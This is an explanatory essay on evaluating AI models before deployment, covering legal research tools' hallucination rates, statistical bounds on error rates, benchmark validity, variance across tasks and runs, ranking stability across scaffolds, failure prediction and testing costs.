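Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A lawyer would need to know the tools' accuracy as well as their hallucination rates to see that they were not equally useful.

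The questions covered general research, points of law that vary by place or date, and simple facts about cases, and some were based on a false assumption. One of these was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had dissented and invented further details. A test without false-assumption questions would have missed this failure.

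The researchers tested the tools in 2024, and the companies have changed them since, so the percentages don't apply to today's products. The questions were also meant to be challenging, so a law firm's everyday questions might produce fewer errors. A tool can cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, so a lawyer has to read the case as well as confirm that it exists.

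## What should be tested before relying on a model for a task?

The most direct way to find out how well a model will do a task is to test it on real cases, with the instructions and software that people will use. Establishing a lower error rate takes more cases, and the result applies only to the kinds of cases tested.

### How many tests are enough

A model that makes no mistakes in n tests may still have a true error rate above zero. If that rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but very short tests, it is close to:

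upper bound = 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A perfect score on MedQA's 1,273 questions would therefore show, at best, that the error rate is below about 0.24%. A single mistake would raise that bound to about 0.37%. If 64 of the questions were about drug interactions, a perfect score on those would show only that the error rate on drug interactions is below about 4.6%. The same formula works for any failure that testers can recognise, so a hospital could count only high-risk errors.

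When a model makes some errors in testing, the upper bound on its error rate still matters more than the observed rate. In an invented example from Zhao, a company will accept a customer-support model only if the upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Testing gives an observed rate of 1.8% but an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company can't yet accept the model, even though its true rate may well be below 2.5%.

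These bounds assume that the tests are independent, resemble real use and are marked correctly. Asking one question ten times doesn't count as ten tests. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses that share users, documents or earlier conversation can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

Adding more tests doesn't make up for unrealistic ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged. A high score on such tasks is weak evidence that an agent can change a booking.

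Many agent benchmarks also use a language model to simulate the customer. In another study that Caban cites, agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model was used for this. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Testing with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with Standard American English speakers, so a company's results could depend on who its customers are.

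Caban argues that the losses from such problems multiply together. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of the useful information, the simulated customers 80% and the marking 75%, only 42% remains. He offers this as a rule of thumb, and he couldn't measure the loss from marking for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

A tester who can afford 400 attempts could try 400 tasks once each or 20 tasks 20 times each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to work out the uncertainty in each case. With M tasks and N runs of each:

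variance of the average = T/M + R/(MN)

T is the variance in the true success rate across tasks, and R is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Their worked example uses simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the average success rate is 48.25%. The variance splits as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share of the total | Standard error from this source alone |
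|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | 0.0050 | 93% | 7.1 points |
| Differences between runs | 0.0004 | 7% | 2.0 points |
| Both | 0.0054 | 100% | 7.3 points |

A tester who treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would calculate a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) of only 2.5 points. They would then report a margin of error of about 5 points either way, when the correct margin is about 14.

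Even with unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks, the standard error would not fall below about 7.1 points. Trying 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 2.5 points, with no more attempts than running 20 tasks 20 times each. But single runs can't show whether the model would succeed again on the same task, so a tester who cares about consistency could run most tasks once and repeat a smaller sample many times.

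The standard error is 2.0 points for someone who needs only those 20 tasks, such as a company that produces the same 20 reports every week. Differences between tasks add no uncertainty in that case, because there are no other tasks to generalise to.

### When more questions don't help

An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its replies into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 agent benchmarks to find out how far a ranking of models would hold up with other tasks and other scaffolds. They call this reliability, but it is a property of the ranking, not of any model, so "stability" is a clearer word for it here. It runs from 0 to 1. With t tasks and s scaffolds:

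stability = V / (V + A/t + B/s + C/(ts))

V is the variance from lasting differences between models. A is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better, and B is the same for scaffolds. C is everything left over.

Suppose V is 1, A is 2, B is 1 and C is 3.3. These invented values give the following results:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.65 |
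| Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.77 |

Doubling the tasks and doubling the scaffolds both double the number of attempts, but only the second improves the ranking much.

Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Across nine benchmarks, the stability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by less than 0.1 on each. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, stability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

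Rankings of complete systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold) were much more stable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A buyer should therefore test the whole product they plan to use. A leaderboard may rank a model highly because of software the buyer won't have.

Using varied benchmarks helps when comparing models across many kinds of agent work. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise stability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Someone with a single narrow task needs more examples of that task rather than more benchmarks.

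### Predicting failures question by question

An average score gives every question the same predicted chance of success, so you can't use it to decide which answers to check. Zhou and colleagues tried to do better with the general scales described earlier. GPT-4o rates how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right.

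To make predictions, a small program learns from a model's past results how the ratings relate to success. The researchers compared it with two programs that worked from the wording of the question. The scores below measure discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They are averages for 15 models, with more weight on the accurate ones:

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
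|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the abilities demanded | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ratings were also well calibrated. Predicted and actual success differed by an average of about 1 point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

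Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and a person checks the 20% of its answers that were predicted least likely to be right. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the checker would catch about 57% of the errors with a discrimination score of 0.84 and about 45% with a score of 0.75, compared with 20% by checking at random. The predictions would save a lot of work, but about half of the errors would remain in the unchecked answers.

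Predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models. Discrimination fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think they had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. That is a concern for current models, which are stronger still. These figures come from the 2025 preprint, not the final version published in *Nature* in 2026.

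A second project, *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model's failures can be predicted well enough to set a safe limit on its use. It paired each of 41 models with 12 simple predictors, which estimated the model's chance of success from the question alone. For each pair, *PredictaBoard* measured the largest share of questions the model could accept while keeping its errors below a chosen limit.

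Most predictors were close to chance, and only a few reached a discrimination of about 0.7. At an error limit of 20%, the best pairs could still accept many questions, but the share fell sharply at 10% and 5%, and was near zero for every pair at stricter limits. Results were also worse on a benchmark the predictors hadn't been trained on. The best pair at one limit wasn't always the best at another, so users need to decide how many errors they can tolerate before choosing a pair.

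The two studies disagree less than their scores suggest. Zhou and colleagues' question set mixed 20 benchmarks, some very easy and some very hard, and even the summary of a question's words predicted success well on familiar tasks. Similar summaries did poorly in *PredictaBoard*, where the familiar questions all came from one difficult benchmark. Predicting that a model will do better on simple date questions than on advanced chemistry is easier than predicting which chemistry questions it will miss. Someone with one narrow task faces the harder problem, so the *PredictaBoard* results may be the better guide to how well simple predictors will work for them.

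People's forecasts aren't a good substitute for testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one study in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed, and another in which people expected too much of models they had used before, especially of larger models when the stakes were high.

### The same model for different users

Zhao argues that testers should begin with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of request a group of users makes and how common each one is. Users ask for different things, so the same model can be more reliable for one group than for another. In Zhao's example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's requests resembled the first test and 20% the second, the model would get about 84% right. With the shares reversed, it would get about 62% right.

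A profile also has to cover the ways people phrase each request. Zhao cites experiments in which changing only the prompt's format changed Llama 2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. That doesn't show how often real users would have trouble, because nobody knows how many of them use the formats that lower accuracy. Customer messages would be better test material than variants a researcher invented.

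Before they start, testers also need to decide what counts as a failure. If a customer-support model passes a billing dispute to a person, one company may count that as a success and another as a failure.

Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and retesting the parts affected. Milletarì and Kundu tested Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on 507 business tasks in five areas, before and after extra training. The average success rate rose in every area, by 4 to 15 points, but the measured rate fell on 126 tasks. Many of those falls could be due to chance, but a company that depended on one of the tasks would need to check.

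Zhao presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet tested the whole method on a real service. Records of how people use a service may be incomplete or private, and some kinds of request may be too rare to measure. A low average failure rate also wouldn't protect against an attacker, who can choose the requests most likely to make the model fail.

### Is this too expensive?

One objection is that nobody has the resources to test every model for every use. If a specialist needs five minutes to mark each answer, marking 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, and the work may have to be repeated for a new version of the model. Developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a small clinic may have no specialist available.

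The amount of testing needed depends on the stakes. A shop that can tolerate errors in 5% of its product descriptions needs about 60 tests with no errors, which one person could mark in a day. Testers can also test rare but important requests without waiting for users to make them. A hospital could test 300 questions about drug interactions and 300 routine ones, then weight the results by how common each kind is. For later versions of a model, Zhao suggests light monitoring between full rounds of testing.

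Shared benchmarks can also be made cheaper. Running Hardy and colleagues' nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. They estimate that a balanced selection of tasks would rank models with equal stability for about $19,000, and that about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a stability of about 0.71. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same ability profiles from a small part of their question set, and *Scales++* (2025) uses their scales to choose smaller sets of test questions. These savings apply to comparing models or describing their abilities, but showing that an error rate is below 0.1% still takes 3,000 tests without an error.

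The objection is therefore strongest for rare, severe errors. Showing that a model makes a fatal mistake less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a fatal mistake, more than almost any user could run. For such errors, it makes more sense to limit the damage a mistake can do. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. For example, a pharmacy could let a model suggest doses but not send prescriptions.

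### What size and average scores are still good for

Buyers can't test hundreds of models on their own cases, so they still need average scores to make a shortlist. Zhou and colleagues also accept that average accuracy can help in choosing a system.

Parameter count helps a buyer judge whether a model will fit on their machines and which model to try next. If a small model nearly passes the buyer's own test, a larger one from the same family is worth trying, though the benefit may be small. Zhou and colleagues found that abilities generally rose with parameter count but barely improved between the two largest models in either the Llama family or the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

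Once the choice is down to three or four models, testing them on a few hundred real cases can separate a good model from a poor one. On 300 cases, a model that is right 95% of the time will almost always score higher than one that is right 85% of the time. The same test can't reliably separate 95% from 97%, a difference of about six answers. When models are that close, the buyer would do better to read the wrong answers and choose the model whose mistakes would do the least harm.
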